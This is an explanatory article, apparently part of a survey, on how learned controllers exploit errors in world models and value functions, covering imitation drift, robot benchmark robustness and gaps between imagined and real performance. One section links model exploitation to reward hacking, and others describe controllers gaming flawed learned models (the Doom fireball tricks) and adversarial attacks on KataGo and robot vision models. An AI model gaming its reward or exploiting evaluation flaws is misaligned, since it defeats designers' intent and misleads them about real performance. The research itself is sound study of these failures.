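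So replanning helps when each real step brings the system closer to its goal or into a state where the model is more accurate. *Dream-MPC* (2026) found only small differences between predicted and actual reward on a two-link pendulum swing-up task. The paper suggests this was probably because the controller used a short planning horizon and replanned at every step, but it doesn't test this explanation. A shorter horizon would not have helped the cart, because its model is wrong about the first push. Retraining on the failed push might have helped, because the recorded result differs from the model's prediction.

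### How value learning spreads overestimates

Training a Q-function involves the same kind of selection, because the target for Q(s, a) includes the estimated value of the best next action:

r + γ × max Q(s', a')

The maximum over next actions a' selects the highest estimate, so that value tends to be too high even when the errors in Q average zero.

This overestimate affects only one decision in planning, but in value learning it becomes part of a training target. The update fits Q to the inflated target, and the next update takes a maximum over values that are already inflated.

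A simplified calculation shows how this can build up. Suppose that every state offers ten equally good actions, and that Q has fresh, independent errors with a standard deviation of 1 at each update. If Q is already too high by b on average, the next target will be too high by

γ × (b + 1.54)

With γ = 0.9 and b starting at zero, the overestimate grows to 1.4, 2.6, then 3.8, and settles at about 13.9. With γ = 0.99 it settles at about 152. Real errors are correlated and real actions differ in value, so these numbers exaggerate the effect. Overestimating every action equally would do no harm, because their ranking would stay the same.

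The overestimates are unequal when the controller learns offline. The cart's recordings contain no hard pushes, so no training target corrects the value of a push of 3, but the maximum still includes that push. Suppose that the true value of every action is 0 and γ is 0.9, but the network gives a push of 3 at s = 3 a value of 5. The recordings include a push of 1 that takes the cart from 2 to 3, so its target is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. Later updates give a push of 1 from s = 1 a target of 4.05, and then a push of 1 from s = 0 a target of about 3.6.

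An error about a push that nobody tried has now changed the values of three pushes that are in the data. The usual test would not reveal it, because the targets contain the same error and Q can match them exactly on every recorded transition.

A controller that learns by trial and error will probably try the overrated push, observe a poor reward, and lower its estimate. On a real machine, though, finding the mistake this way can be expensive or dangerous.

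### Exploitation as a reversed ranking

In the cart's table of plans, the model doesn't only overrate the winner. It ranks the three plans in exactly the wrong order. Bhamidipaty, Whitammer and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, use this kind of reversal to define model exploitation. Let J(π) be the expected discounted reward of a policy π in the real environment, and let Ĵ(π) be the reward that the learned model predicts for it. The model is exploitable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π' for which

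Ĵ(π) > Ĵ(π') and J(π') > J(π)

A model is exploitable if one policy has a higher value than another under the model but a lower value in the real environment. The definition depends only on the order of the policies' values, so a model that overestimates every policy's value by 100 isn't exploitable, despite its enormous errors. A very accurate model can still be exploitable if it reverses the order of two policies that are almost equally good.

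Their main theorem is that some reversal is unavoidable on any policy set that contains an *open subset*. A policy here assigns a probability to each action in each state. A set contains an open subset if it includes some policy and every other policy whose probabilities are close enough to that policy's. The set of all such policies meets this condition. The theorem does not apply if the model or the environment gives every policy the same value, or if the two rank all the policies identically.

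The proof considers small changes to a policy's probabilities. The gradient of a value function is the direction of change that increases the value fastest. If the gradients of the predicted value Ĵ and the true value J point in different directions at some policy, some small change raises Ĵ and lowers J. Applying that change and its opposite to the policy gives two new policies that the model ranks in the wrong order.

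In the harder case, the gradients point the same way at every policy in the open subset. Bhamidipaty and colleagues prove that Ĵ and J then rank all policies identically, including those outside the subset. Their proof uses the fact that a policy's value is a ratio of two polynomials in its action probabilities, so agreement in a small region extends to the whole space.

The theorem also applies to the set of policies whose value is within any fixed margin of the best, and to policies that are nearly deterministic. Reversals are therefore not limited to bad policies that no sensible training method would produce.

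When a controller chooses from a finite set of policies, optimisation may not steer it towards its model's errors. Bhamidipaty and colleagues construct a task with two states, two actions and three policies. One policy earns a reward of 1 at every step in either state, one never earns a reward, and the third earns a reward in only one state. A model will rank these policies correctly however wrong it is about the transitions between the states.

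### The link with reward hacking

The definition of model exploitation adapts one that Joar Skalse and colleagues gave in 2022 for *reward hacking*, in which a system scores well on the reward its designers wrote down but badly on the one they intended. In their definition, the environment stays the same and the two reward functions rank a pair of policies in opposite orders. In model exploitation, the reward is correct but the predicted transitions are wrong.

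Bhamidipaty and colleagues show that every case of exploitation has a matching case of reward hacking. Suppose the model wrongly ranks π above π'. One can then define a second reward function that gives each state-action pair a reward according to how much more often π' visits it than π does. Under this reward π' beats π, so the original and new rewards rank the two policies in opposite orders in the same environment.

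The converse is false, as the task with three policies shows. Changing the sign of its reward would reverse the whole ranking of the policies, but no change to its transitions can do that. Results about reward hacking therefore don't automatically carry over to model errors. Skalse and colleagues had proved that reward hacking is unavoidable on policy sets with an open subset. Bhamidipaty and colleagues found that this proof did not work for transition models, so they constructed a more general one.

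### A safe planning horizon

Under this definition, a reversal involving a millionth of a unit of reward counts as much as one that wrecks a robot. Bhamidipaty and colleagues therefore add a tolerance ε. A model is ε-exploitable if it predicts that the worse of two policies will earn more reward by over ε, when that policy actually earns less by over ε.

They then ask how far ahead a controller can plan before such a reversal becomes possible. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the effective horizon is h = 1/(1 − γ), roughly the number of steps that matter. The model error δ is the largest *total variation distance* between the predicted and true next states for any state and action. This distance is the biggest difference between the probabilities that the model and the environment give to any set of outcomes, so it runs from 0 to 1. No ε-exploitation can occur if h is at most

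H(ε, δ) = ½ × [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)]

The formula follows from a tight version of the simulation lemma, the result that limits the error in a policy's predicted reward. It states that the predicted and true values of any policy differ by at most

B = h − h / (1 + (h − 1)δ)

If the model ranks two policies in the wrong order, and the predicted and true gaps between them both exceed ε, then the two gaps add up to more than 2ε. Their sum equals the model's overestimate of one policy plus its underestimate of the other, which can't exceed 2B. Such a reversal is therefore impossible when B is at most ε, and solving B = ε for h gives the formula.

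With a tolerance of 1, the formula reduces to H = 1 + 1/√δ:

| Model error δ | Safe horizon H | Corresponding discount factor γ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.2 | 0.76 |
| 0.01 | 11 | 0.91 |
| 0.001 | about 33 | 0.97 |
| 0.0001 | 101 | 0.99 |

Planning about ten times as far ahead requires a model that is roughly a hundred times as accurate.

No better formula in terms of ε and δ alone is possible, because the following case reaches the limit. One state gives a reward of 1 per step, and a second state gives no reward and has no way out. In the first state, one action always stays there, and the other moves to the second state with probability 0.01. The model swaps the effects of the two actions. At a horizon of 11, always taking the safe action earns a return of 11 and always taking the risky one earns 10, while the model predicts the opposite. The reversal is exactly 1 and grows with the horizon.

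For most models, the largest reversal will be smaller than the formula allows. Bhamidipaty and colleagues searched random transition models for exploitable pairs. In the two examples they give, both with γ = 0.9, the largest reversals were 0.66 and 4.35, compared with the formula's upper limits of 8.79 and 8.52.

### How much do these results say about real controllers?

The theorems apply only to systems with a finite number of states and actions, whereas a robot's positions and motor commands vary continuously. Bhamidipaty and colleagues leave continuous systems and systems with incomplete observations to future work.

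The model error δ is also a worst case over every state and action, including those far from the data, so engineers cannot estimate it from held-out recordings. For a push of 3 from s = 0, the cart's model assigns probability 1 to a next position of 3, but the real next position is always 0. This gives δ = 1, the largest possible value, and a safe horizon of only 2 at a tolerance of 1. A controller that used only gentle pushes and stayed between 0 and 3 metres on the track would be safe at any horizon, but δ would still be 1 because it does not depend on where the controller goes.

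Total variation distance also ignores the size of the model's error. If the model predicted 2.99 and the cart always arrived at exactly 3, δ would still be 1. The formula is therefore better suited to systems with random outcomes than to a precise machine whose model is off by a centimetre.

A reversed pair can exist without the optimiser choosing the worse policy in it. A planner returns the policy with the highest predicted value, and the reversed pairs may all lie among policies that it would reject anyway. The result about near-best policies partly addresses this, but it also limits the damage, because if two policies are both within 0.01 of the best true value, choosing the worse one lowers the true value by at most 0.01.

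The optimizer's curse explains why a search would favour the overrated policy in a pair. Even combined with the theorem, it doesn't predict how much reward a particular controller will lose, because that depends on the sizes of the errors and on which policies the search covers. Within the safe horizon, the simulation lemma does limit the loss. The planner can overrate its chosen policy by at most B and underrate the best one by at most B, so it loses at most 2B, which is no more than 2ε. For the horizon of 11 in the table, the loss is at most 2 out of a possible 11.

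### Which controllers "exploit" their models?

According to Bhamidipaty and colleagues, the term "model exploitation" has no single origin. Control researchers had long written about model bias and compounding errors. As learned models became popular in the late 2010s, researchers began to describe policies as "exploiting" regions where a model was uncertain, and the full term became common after 2018.

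The word "exploit" fits a controller that optimises against a learned function. This includes a planner that searches a dynamics model, a policy trained inside one, and a controller that picks the action with the highest Q-value. In each case, the optimisation selects an action or a policy partly because of the error, so correcting the error may change the choice.

This explanation applies much less well to a policy that only imitates an expert. *Learning from Observation* (Burnwal, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how such a policy makes a small mistake, reaches a state the expert never visited, and then outputs actions with no basis in the demonstrations. The policy doesn't maximise a predicted reward, so it doesn't favour states where its errors are large. It can still reach those states, and its actions there can be just as bad.

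## How else does a controller reach unfamiliar states?

A controller can leave its training data without searching for high predicted reward. Its own small mistakes can carry it away from the demonstrations, and further training can change which states it visits. Its environment can also change, or an opponent can steer it into unfamiliar states. Even a familiar action can take it outside its data, as when a gentle push moved the cart past 3 metres.

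### Drift in imitation

*Behaviour cloning*, the simplest form of imitation, fits a policy to the expert's recorded actions. A small mistake takes the policy off the expert's path, which makes another mistake more likely. Recordings of good driving, for example, contain few cases of steering back from the edge of the road.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, describe how bad this can get, using a bound that Ross and Bagnell had proved in an earlier paper. Suppose a task lasts T steps and each step costs between 0 and 1. If the policy disagrees with the expert in a fraction e of the states that the expert visits, its total cost exceeds the expert's by at most

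T²e

If each mistake added a cost of 1 and didn't affect later steps, the extra cost over T steps with error rate e would be only Te. With 100 steps and an error rate of 0.01, Te is 1 and T²e is 100, the highest cost possible in a task of that length.

The square appears because e is an average over the whole task. An error rate of 1% over 100 steps means one expected mistake per run. In the worst case, the policy always makes this mistake on the first step and can never undo it, so it pays the full cost at all 100 steps. Less extreme cases fall in between (these figures assume that the expert's own cost is zero):

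| After a mistake | Expected extra cost over 100 steps |
|---|---|
| The policy recovers at once | 1 |
| Every step is wrong until a second mistake cancels the first | 29 |
| Every later step is wrong, and the risk of a first mistake is 1% at each step | 37 |
| Every later step is wrong, and the mistake always comes first | 100 |

The figure of 29 comes from a formula that Ross and colleagues quote for a program that predicts each item in a sequence from the previous one.

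The outcome depends heavily on whether the system can recover from a mistake. Ross and colleagues also prove a bound of uTe, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. u is small for a car that drifts within its lane, but may be close to T for a car that goes over a cliff. In this bound, e is the learned policy's error rate in the states it visits itself, a rate that can't be measured from the original demonstrations.

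### Collecting corrections with DAgger

DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, is an algorithm from the same paper that gathers training data in those states. The expert first performs the task, and the program trains a policy on the recordings. The program then runs that policy and records the states it reaches. The expert labels each state with the action they would have taken. The program adds these labeled states to all the earlier data, trains a new policy, and repeats the cycle. In early rounds the expert can take control for some steps, because a poor policy may otherwise spend most of its time in states a better policy would never reach.

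Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game whose track floats in space, so the kart can fall off anywhere. Extra laps by the human expert didn't improve the policy trained with behaviour cloning, because the laps were similar and didn't show how to recover from a mistake. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off altogether after 15 rounds of about 1,000 examples each.

In Super Mario Bros., the cloned policy often got stuck against obstacles. The expert, a planning program with full access to the game's internal state, always jumped well before reaching them, so the data contained no examples of getting unstuck. DAgger collected these examples once its own policies got stuck.

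The benefit was smaller in a handwriting task, where the program read a word one letter at a time and used its previous prediction as part of the next input. DAgger raised accuracy from 83.6% to 85.5%. The program's predictions affected only a small part of its input, so a mistake couldn't move the input far from the training data.

DAgger requires an expert who can keep labelling new states. It also requires someone to run an imperfect policy, which is harmless in a racing game but could be dangerous in a real car.

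### Why continuous actions can be worse

In the T²e bound, every action is either right or wrong. This works for a game controller with a few buttons, but a learned steering angle will almost never match the expert's exactly. Even an excellent steering policy would therefore have an error rate close to 1, which makes the bound useless.

*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that small differences between an imitator's actions and the expert's can grow exponentially. This can happen even in a stable system, where the effects of a disturbance die away exponentially both under the expert's control and with no control. The paper constructs a family of such systems in which every simple imitator can have an error at least proportional to 1.05^H times the error on the expert's data, where H is the number of steps. Over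 100 steps, that factor is about 130. An imitator counts as simple if its policy is smooth, uses only the current state, and adds either no randomness or the same randomness everywhere.

If the system may be unstable without control, the factor can be 2^H, or about 1,000 after ten steps. No algorithm that learns only from expert demonstrations can avoid this factor in every case. In both results, the growth stops when the cost reaches its upper limit.

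The demonstrations in these cases lack information that the learner needs. Suppose an expert must keep a position x at 0. After an action a, the next position is either 1.1x + a or −1.1x + a, and the learner doesn't know which. The expert stays at 0 and does nothing, so the demonstrations fit both systems perfectly. The policy a = −1.1x removes any deviation in the first system. In the second, it makes the deviation 2.2 times as large at every step, so a one-millimetre error grows to 2.7 metres in ten steps. A policy with memory could tell the systems apart by trying an action and observing which way the position moved, which is why the first result covers only policies that use the current state.

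Simchowitz and colleagues also simulated one of their difficult stable systems. As training went on, the cloned policy's error on held-out demonstrations fell while its error in use rose. Random actions did better than all the learned policies, because the system settled on its own. The researchers built this system to be hard, so we can't infer from it how often ordinary robots behave this way.

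They also prove that plain behaviour cloning avoids exponential growth in error if the expert's data are spread widely enough around the usual path. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to systems that are not stable without control in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*. They add random noise to the expert's actions during some demonstrations, so that the recordings include small deviations and the expert's response to them. In simulations of a running robot, enough noise worked about as well as methods that repeatedly consult the expert.

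For systems that are already stable, they recommend action chunks, in which the policy outputs several actions to execute before it observes the state again. Many robot arms qualify, because a low-level controller already moves the arm to whatever position the policy commands. Feedback helped the cart when each correction brought it closer to its target, but in a stable system, frequent feedback from a flawed policy can amplify a deviation that would have shrunk on its own during a chunk.

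These results weaken the case for DAgger as the standard remedy. An expert may not need to label each new policy's mistakes if the original demonstrations already show how to recover from small ones.

### When the policy improves

Any training that changes a policy also changes which states it visits. Suppose a dynamics model has an average error of 0.01 in most states and 1 in a few rare ones. If a policy spends 0.1% of its time in the rare states, the model's average error over the states it visits is about 0.011. If a better policy spends 30% of its time there, the average error is about 0.31. The error grows nearly 30-fold because the policy visits different states, even though the model hasn't changed.

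In the helicopter example from *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2012), engineers fit a model to data from near the desired flight path and use it to train a policy. The policy flies the helicopter into regions where the model is bad, and performs poorly. The paper's remedy, which resembles DAgger, is to fly the current policy, add the new data and some separate exploration data, refit the model, and repeat.

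However, *Live in the Moment* (2022) points out that a model trained on data from every past policy has to fit many states that the current policy no longer visits. The model's average error is therefore again a poor guide to its error in the states the current policy reaches.

Robot developers now face the same problem when they train vision-language-action models inside world models. *Rollback* (2026) describes a world model fine-tuned on recordings of people operating a robot remotely. The recordings contain the contacts and movements that skilled operators produce, but few that occur when a policy fails or succeeds in a new way. The world model might then predict that a block stays upright when it should topple, and the training program would record a success.

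*World-VLA-Loop* (2026) reports that developers further trained an imitation-trained policy in a world model because its movements were imprecise. The policy learned to move in front of a cube because the world model predicted this movement inaccurately. Selection for high predicted reward contributed, but the new policy's behavior also went beyond what the model had learned. After the developers added real runs of the policy to the world model's training data, the next round of training produced more precise movements.

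Real runs take time, so *WoVR* (2026) refits its world model only occasionally, using a limited number of runs after a stage of policy training. Refitting always lags behind the policy, because nobody can record the policy's new behaviour until the policy has changed.

### When the world changes

A controller can also meet unfamiliar conditions even when its policy stays fixed. Burnwal and colleagues note that mechanical faults, a low battery, different surface friction and heavier loads can all change a robot's dynamics. They also warn against assuming that two robots of the same make behave identically.

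Such changes may leave the state and action looking familiar. If someone greased the first three metres of the cart's track, a gentle push there would still be in distribution, but the model's prediction would be wrong. Moving a camera, by contrast, gives a policy that works from images an unfamiliar input, even if the robot and the objects are in familiar positions.

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured several of these effects on vision-language-action models in LIBERO, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. The table gives success rates in percent for four of the models.

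| Model | No change | Camera moved | Arm starts in a new pose | Lighting changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 4.4 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 79.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 85.8 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | 95.3 | 16.8 | 43.7 | 68.2 |

A camera on the robot's wrist helped a lot when other cameras were moved or the lighting changed, probably because its close-up view stayed much the same. When Fei and colleagues replaced the main camera's image with a black frame, three models with wrist cameras still succeeded in 43% to 67% of attempts. For several models, moving the target object reduced success much more than adding distracting objects did, which suggests that these models had partly memorised where to reach.

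Newer models do better but have the same weak spots. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) tested six of them on tasks from the same benchmark. On average, they succeeded 58% of the time with changed cameras and 60% with changes to the robot. The most robust model averaged 85% over six kinds of change. The model that scored highest under normal conditions fell to 74% on average, and to 40% when the camera changed.

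Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-MOR*, extended the tests to faults in the control loop. They applied 22 kinds of disturbance to seven models, one at a time and at three strengths, with 13,200 disturbed runs per model. Success rates fell from 79–97% to 40–63%. On average, the models kept 48% of their normal success rate when commands reached the arm late and 70% when the friction and mass of objects changed. With a delay of five time steps, the longest tested, they kept between 16% and 45%. *RobustVLA* (2025) also reports that small motor-calibration errors and delays caused large failures in existing models.

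Unfamiliarity doesn't explain all of these losses. The most damaging disturbance in Chen and colleagues' tests covered between 10% and 40% of the camera image, which removes information any controller would need. A delay makes a task harder even for a controller that has trained with delays. Separating the effect of unfamiliarity from that of added difficulty would require training a model under each disturbance and measuring how much of the lost success it regains.

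There is less evidence from physical robots. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) reports tests of a robot placing headphones on a stand. A policy trained on several camera views succeeded in 5 of 30 attempts when the cameras were in positions absent from its training data. Training that encouraged the policy to choose consistent actions across views raised this to 14 of 30. The same method succeeded in all 30 attempts at an easier task with a laptop lid. The headphones require precise alignment, and an unfamiliar viewpoint makes depth hard to judge.

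### When an opponent chooses the state

An opponent can look for unfamiliar states on purpose. In 2022, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to beat KataGo, a Go program far stronger than human players. Their program eventually won over 97% of its games, although it didn't play Go well by ordinary standards. It lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones that KataGo wrongly treated as safe, then captured the ring. KataGo had learned mostly by playing against itself, and such positions rarely arise in those games. Because KataGo had the exact rules, it could work out correctly what each move would do to the board, so the error lay in its learned judgement of positions and moves.

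In 2024, Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences: training on hand-made examples of the ring, repeated training against new attackers, and a different network architecture. Some stopped the known attacks, but none withstood an attacker newly trained against it. Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were still variations on the ring.

Robots face a related risk if someone can alter their camera images. Some recent models, called world-action models, predict an action together with the future scene. Researchers reported in July 2026 that small changes to the images could make these models fail at their tasks, in some cases while the predicted scene still looked normal. This matters if designers rely on comparing the action with the predicted scene to catch bad actions. *Towards Safe World Models* separates such deliberate manipulation from failures that arise without an attacker,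 because investigators need to know which occurred to find the cause.

### Which shifts can designers foresee?

Drift in imitation learning is probably the easiest to foresee, because the policy is fixed and designers can run it in simulation or under supervision to see where it goes wrong. Designers also know that every policy update will change which states the controller visits, but they can't tell which new states matter until the updated policy runs.

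Changes in the world are usually harder to predict than changes to the policy. Designers can list likely ones, such as poor lighting or a heavier load, but may not guess which will matter. Chen and colleagues found that adding one irrelevant clause to the instruction reduced two models' success to almost nothing, while the other five kept 60% to 73% of theirs. One of the two had coped reasonably well with the other changes to its instructions. These tests applied only one change at a time, but real changes can occur together. However, a factory with constant lighting and identical parts may be easier to predict than the next version of a policy.

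A capable opponent is the hardest source of unfamiliar states to plan for, because it can study the finished controller and choose a situation the designers didn't test.

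## How large is the effect in experiments?

In published experiments, the gap between what a learned model predicts and what the controller achieves ranges from more than tenfold to less than two percentage points. Sometimes the real result is better than the prediction. Researchers usually measure the gap by running a policy in the learned model and again in the environment it imitates, then comparing the scores. That environment is often a video game or a physics simulator, so a "real" result is one obtained outside the learned model, not necessarily on a physical machine.

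### Two early demonstrations

The best-known example comes from *World Models* (2018), which shares its title with the 2026 survey. David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained a controller to play a scene from the video game Doom in which the player has to dodge fireballs that monsters shoot across a room. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, and an average above 750 counts as solving the task.

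Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games played with random moves. One network learned to compress each frame into 64 numbers, and another learned to predict the next compressed frame and whether the player would die. The two networks formed a playable imitation of the game. An evolutionary search then adjusted a small controller (1,088 parameters) to survive as long as possible inside the imitation.

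In early runs, the search found two tricks that don't work in Doom itself. The controller could move in a way that kept the simulated monsters from firing at all during some games, and when a fireball did begin to form, it could move to make the fireball vanish.

The second network predicts a range of possible next frames, and a setting called *temperature* controls how randomly the program picks among them. Ha and Schmidhuber trained a controller at each of five temperatures and tested each one in 100 real games. The table gives their average survival times and standard deviations.

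| Temperature | Score in the learned model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |

Random moves scored 210 in the real game. At the lowest temperature, the controller therefore did no better than chance in the game, despite scoring almost the maximum in the model. Choosing the temperature by the model's score would have selected the worst of the five controllers. At 1.15 and 1.30, the model was harder than the game, and the controllers scored higher in the game than in the model.

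Exploitation explains only part of the gap. At a temperature of 0.10, the monsters in the learned model never fired, whatever the controller did. Every policy survives without fireballs, so training at that temperature couldn't teach the controller to dodge. The vanishing fireballs are a clearer case of exploitation, because they depended on how the controller moved. The controller could also read the model's internal memory, which Ha and Schmidhuber think made such exploits easier to find.

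The other early demonstration used a value function instead of a dynamics model. In *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) trained controllers for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, from recordings alone. They used DDPG, an algorithm that learns a Q-function and trains a policy to choose the actions that the Q-function scores highest. They ran it on three kinds of recordings, all made by other DDPG controllers.

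| Recordings | What happened to the controller trained on them |
|---|---|
| Everything another controller did in a million steps of training, with a lot of random noise added to its actions | It did worse than the other controller, and its value estimates were highly unstable |
| The experience of another controller, with both learning from the same data at the same time | It did worse in every trial, and its value estimates diverged while the other controller's stayed stable |
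| A million steps by a fully trained controller | It soon chose actions the expert had not taken, its value estimates diverged, and it failed to learn |

The second row is the most informative because both controllers used the same algorithm and data, but only one chose the actions that produced the data, so only that one could correct its overestimates.

The third row shows that good data can still be too narrow. Fujimoto and colleagues list three possible sources of error: missing actions, too few samples of random outcomes, and training that gives most weight to state-action pairs that are common in the data rather than those the new policy chooses. Their experiments don't separate these causes. A follow-up, *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019), found that existing algorithms also did worse on Atari games than the policy that had collected their data, so the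 problem also occurs when the set of possible actions is finite.

### Short rollouts from real states

A year after the Doom experiment, Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, found very little exploitation. Their method, model-based policy optimization (MBPO), starts each imagined sequence, or *rollout*, from a state the robot has actually visited. It predicts only a few steps ahead and uses the predictions as extra training data for SAC, a standard model-free algorithm. MBPO also keeps collecting real data and refitting its model, an ensemble of networks.

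On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, MBPO did as well after 300,000 real steps as SAC after three million. The best schedule for Hopper lengthened the rollouts from 1 step to 15 during training, but single-step rollouts gave much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps gave worse results, even though Janner and colleagues judged the model accurate enough over that length. At 500 steps, the predictions were too inaccurate for the policy to learn effectively.

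They then compared the reward a trained Hopper policy earned in the model with its reward in the simulator, and found the two highly correlated. Across all their tasks, the model tended to predict less reward than the policy earned. Short rollouts probably helped a lot, but the ensemble and the steady supply of new data may have helped too.

Janner and colleagues also derived a limit on how far a policy's real return can fall below its return in k-step rollouts. After some rearrangement, it reads

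shortfall ≤ 2r_max/(1 − γ) × [γ^k × ε_π/(1 − γ) + k × ε_m]

Here r_max is the largest reward per step, ε_π is the largest difference in action probabilities between the new policy and the policy that collected the data, and ε_m is the model's error in the states the new policy visits. With short rollouts, the training data mostly reflect the old policy's behaviour. Longer rollouts reflect the new policy better but contain more of the model's errors.

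Going from k steps to k + 1 reduces the first term in the brackets by γ^k × ε_π and increases the second by ε_m. An extra step therefore improves the limit only while

ε_m < γ^k × ε_π

With γ = 0.99 and ε_π = 0.1, the best rollout length is 69 steps if the model's error is 0.05, and 11 steps if it is 0.09. If the error is above 0.1, the bound is lowest when the controller doesn't use the model at all. These numbers come from a worst-case bound, so they are more useful for understanding the trade-off than for choosing a setting.

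### One method, two benchmarks

MBPO became a popular basis for later algorithms, mostly because of its results in OpenAI Gym, a collection of simulated tasks. *Stealing That Free Lunch* (Barkley and Fridovich-Keil, 2024; published at ICML 2025) tested it on the DeepMind Control Suite, a second collection that has similar robots and uses the same physics engine.

In six Gym tasks, MBPO learned faster than SAC and finished with higher rewards. In the DeepMind suite, with the same settings, it never improved on a random policy in 6 of 15 tasks, although SAC learned all six. Without the model-generated data, MBPO is the same as SAC, so those data must have caused the failure. A second method, ALM, which trains its policy on predicted latent states, failed on the same six tasks but learned them once Barkley and Fridovich-Keil removed the model-generated data.

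To find out why, they measured the model's error as a percentage of the size of the quantity it was predicting. The error settled well below 25% in all six Gym tasks, but above 25% in the failed tasks. In the DeepMind version of Hopper it settled above 100%, which is worse than always predicting zero.

These errors occurred on the model's own training data, so the model was wrong even about familiar inputs. In most of the failures, MBPO's Q-function gave values that were far too low or close to zero. It overestimated values mainly on the tasks with a four-legged robot. Inaccurate predictions can therefore make a controller fail even when it does not favour actions whose value it overestimates.

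Barkley and Fridovich-Keil also replaced the learned model with the simulator, which gives perfect predictions. MBPO then learned in tasks where it had failed completely, but in four of the six tasks it still did not consistently learn faster than SAC. Model error was therefore only part of the problem. The policy and value networks also gradually lost their ability to learn. Resetting these networks every 20,000 steps let MBPO learn the two four-legged tasks, but SAC with the same resets did even better on most tasks. A search over 174 combinations of settings, with 441 training runs, found none that worked consistently.

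The paper overstates its results when it concludes that model-generated data hurt learning in all 15 DeepMind tasks. It also reports that MBPO learned as quickly as SAC in some of them. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil point out that DreamerV3, another program that trains on imagined experience, does very well in the DeepMind suite. The finding is a reason not to judge a method on one benchmark, but it doesn't rule out learning from a model.

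### Can a world model predict a robot's success rate?

Robot developers now use video-generating world models to test and train policies. Testing a fixed policy is easier than training one, because testing doesn't select for behaviour that the model overrates.

In *PrimeSim*, Davies, Ma and colleagues (2026) built a world model from 30,110 hours of robot recordings. They tested eight policies from the same 300 starting states, once in the world model and once in LIBERO, the simulated robot-arm benchmark. A separate image classifier labeled each attempt in the world model as a success or failure based on the generated frames. Success rates in LIBERO ranged from 29% to 85%, and the world model ranked all eight policies correctly. Its predicted success rates were off by 2.8 percentage points on average and never by more than 7.

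A second world model in the same test was off by 8.3 points on average. It underrated the three best policies by 12 to 18 points, whereas exploitation would lead to overrating. Developers who used it to pick the best version of a policy might still have chosen badly.

*DreamTrue* (2026) describes the more familiar error. It compares world models on three simulated tasks for a two-armed robot, using 240 action sequences from four policies. The baseline model showed robots completing tasks when they had really missed the object. A line fitted to its results is

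predicted success = 0.919 × real success + 0.087

According to this line, a policy that really succeeds 10% of the time would appear to succeed 18% of the time, while one that always succeeds would get almost exactly the right score. The baseline's average error was 12.9 points, compared with 7.1 for DreamTrue's model. Each combination of task, difficulty and policy had only ten sequences, so one wrong video could shift a success rate by ten points.

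Tests on physical robots are less precise. The later *WoVR+* ran 120 imagined and 120 real attempts for each of six task-policy pairs, and reports a correlation of 0.97 between imagined and real success rates. *PlayWorld* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.88 across 18 policies, with 20 real attempts for each. In 20 attempts, a policy that succeeds half the time will often score anywhere from 40% to 60%, and this random variation alone would lower the correlation.

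A high correlation also doesn't rule out a large bias. If a model added 20 points to every real success rate, the correlation would still be perfect. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) found that policies made more progress on the tasks in both of the models it tested than on the real robot. Its comparison had only five real attempts for each task and policy, so the direction of the bias is more credible than its size.

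### Training robot policies in imagination

Training a policy inside a world model is a harder test, because the policy can learn to exploit the model's errors. Davies and colleagues started with a policy trained by imitation and ran 200 steps of reinforcement learning entirely inside PrimeSim, without using LIBERO.

| | Success in PrimeSim | Success in LIBERO |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60.1% | 61.7% |
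| After 200 steps | 71.9% | 73.2% |

The imagined gain was 11.8 points and the real gain was 11.5, so almost all of the improvement carried over. This is good evidence that training in a world model need not lead to exploitation, but the case was favourable because the training was short and the starting policy had already learned from demonstrations of the same ten tasks. Davies and colleagues note that all their tests of policies acting in the model used simulation as the reference, and it is still unknown whether PrimeSim can improve a policy on a physical robot.

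*HaWMPO* (2026) gives an indirect estimate of how much hallucinated rollouts reduce a policy's success rate. It compares several ways to train the same policy in a fixed world model for 200 steps, then tests each result in LIBERO. The original policy succeeded about 49% of the time. Two existing methods raised this to 57% and 61%, and HaWMPO, which penalises rollouts that look hallucinated, raised it to 64%. If the penalty accounts for the difference, hallucination lowered the other methods' success rates by 3 to 7 percentage points. Those methods still achieved most of HaWMPO's improvement over the original policy.

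Several groups have also improved physical robots this way. In *Achieve What You Imagined* (2026), reinforcement learning with feedback from a world model raised average success on four tasks from 43% to 75%. *World4RL* (2025) reports 93% over six tasks after training in imagination, with 20 attempts per task. The robot and the objects started each attempt in the same positions, which keeps the policy close to familiar states. *WorldSample* (2026) mixed generated data with real practice and reached 82%, compared with 56% for a method that used only real practice. These success rates were measured on physical robots, so they show that training in imagination can work, but they don't measure how much the models overrated the policies.

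### When imagined scores rise and real scores collapse

*Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality* (2026) reports the clearest recent failure, in a policy for a ten-hero team battle game that was trained on long rollouts in a learned model. Past a certain point, further training cut the policy's real win rate to nearly zero within a handful of updates, while the model predicted steady progress. This happened at every learning rate tried.

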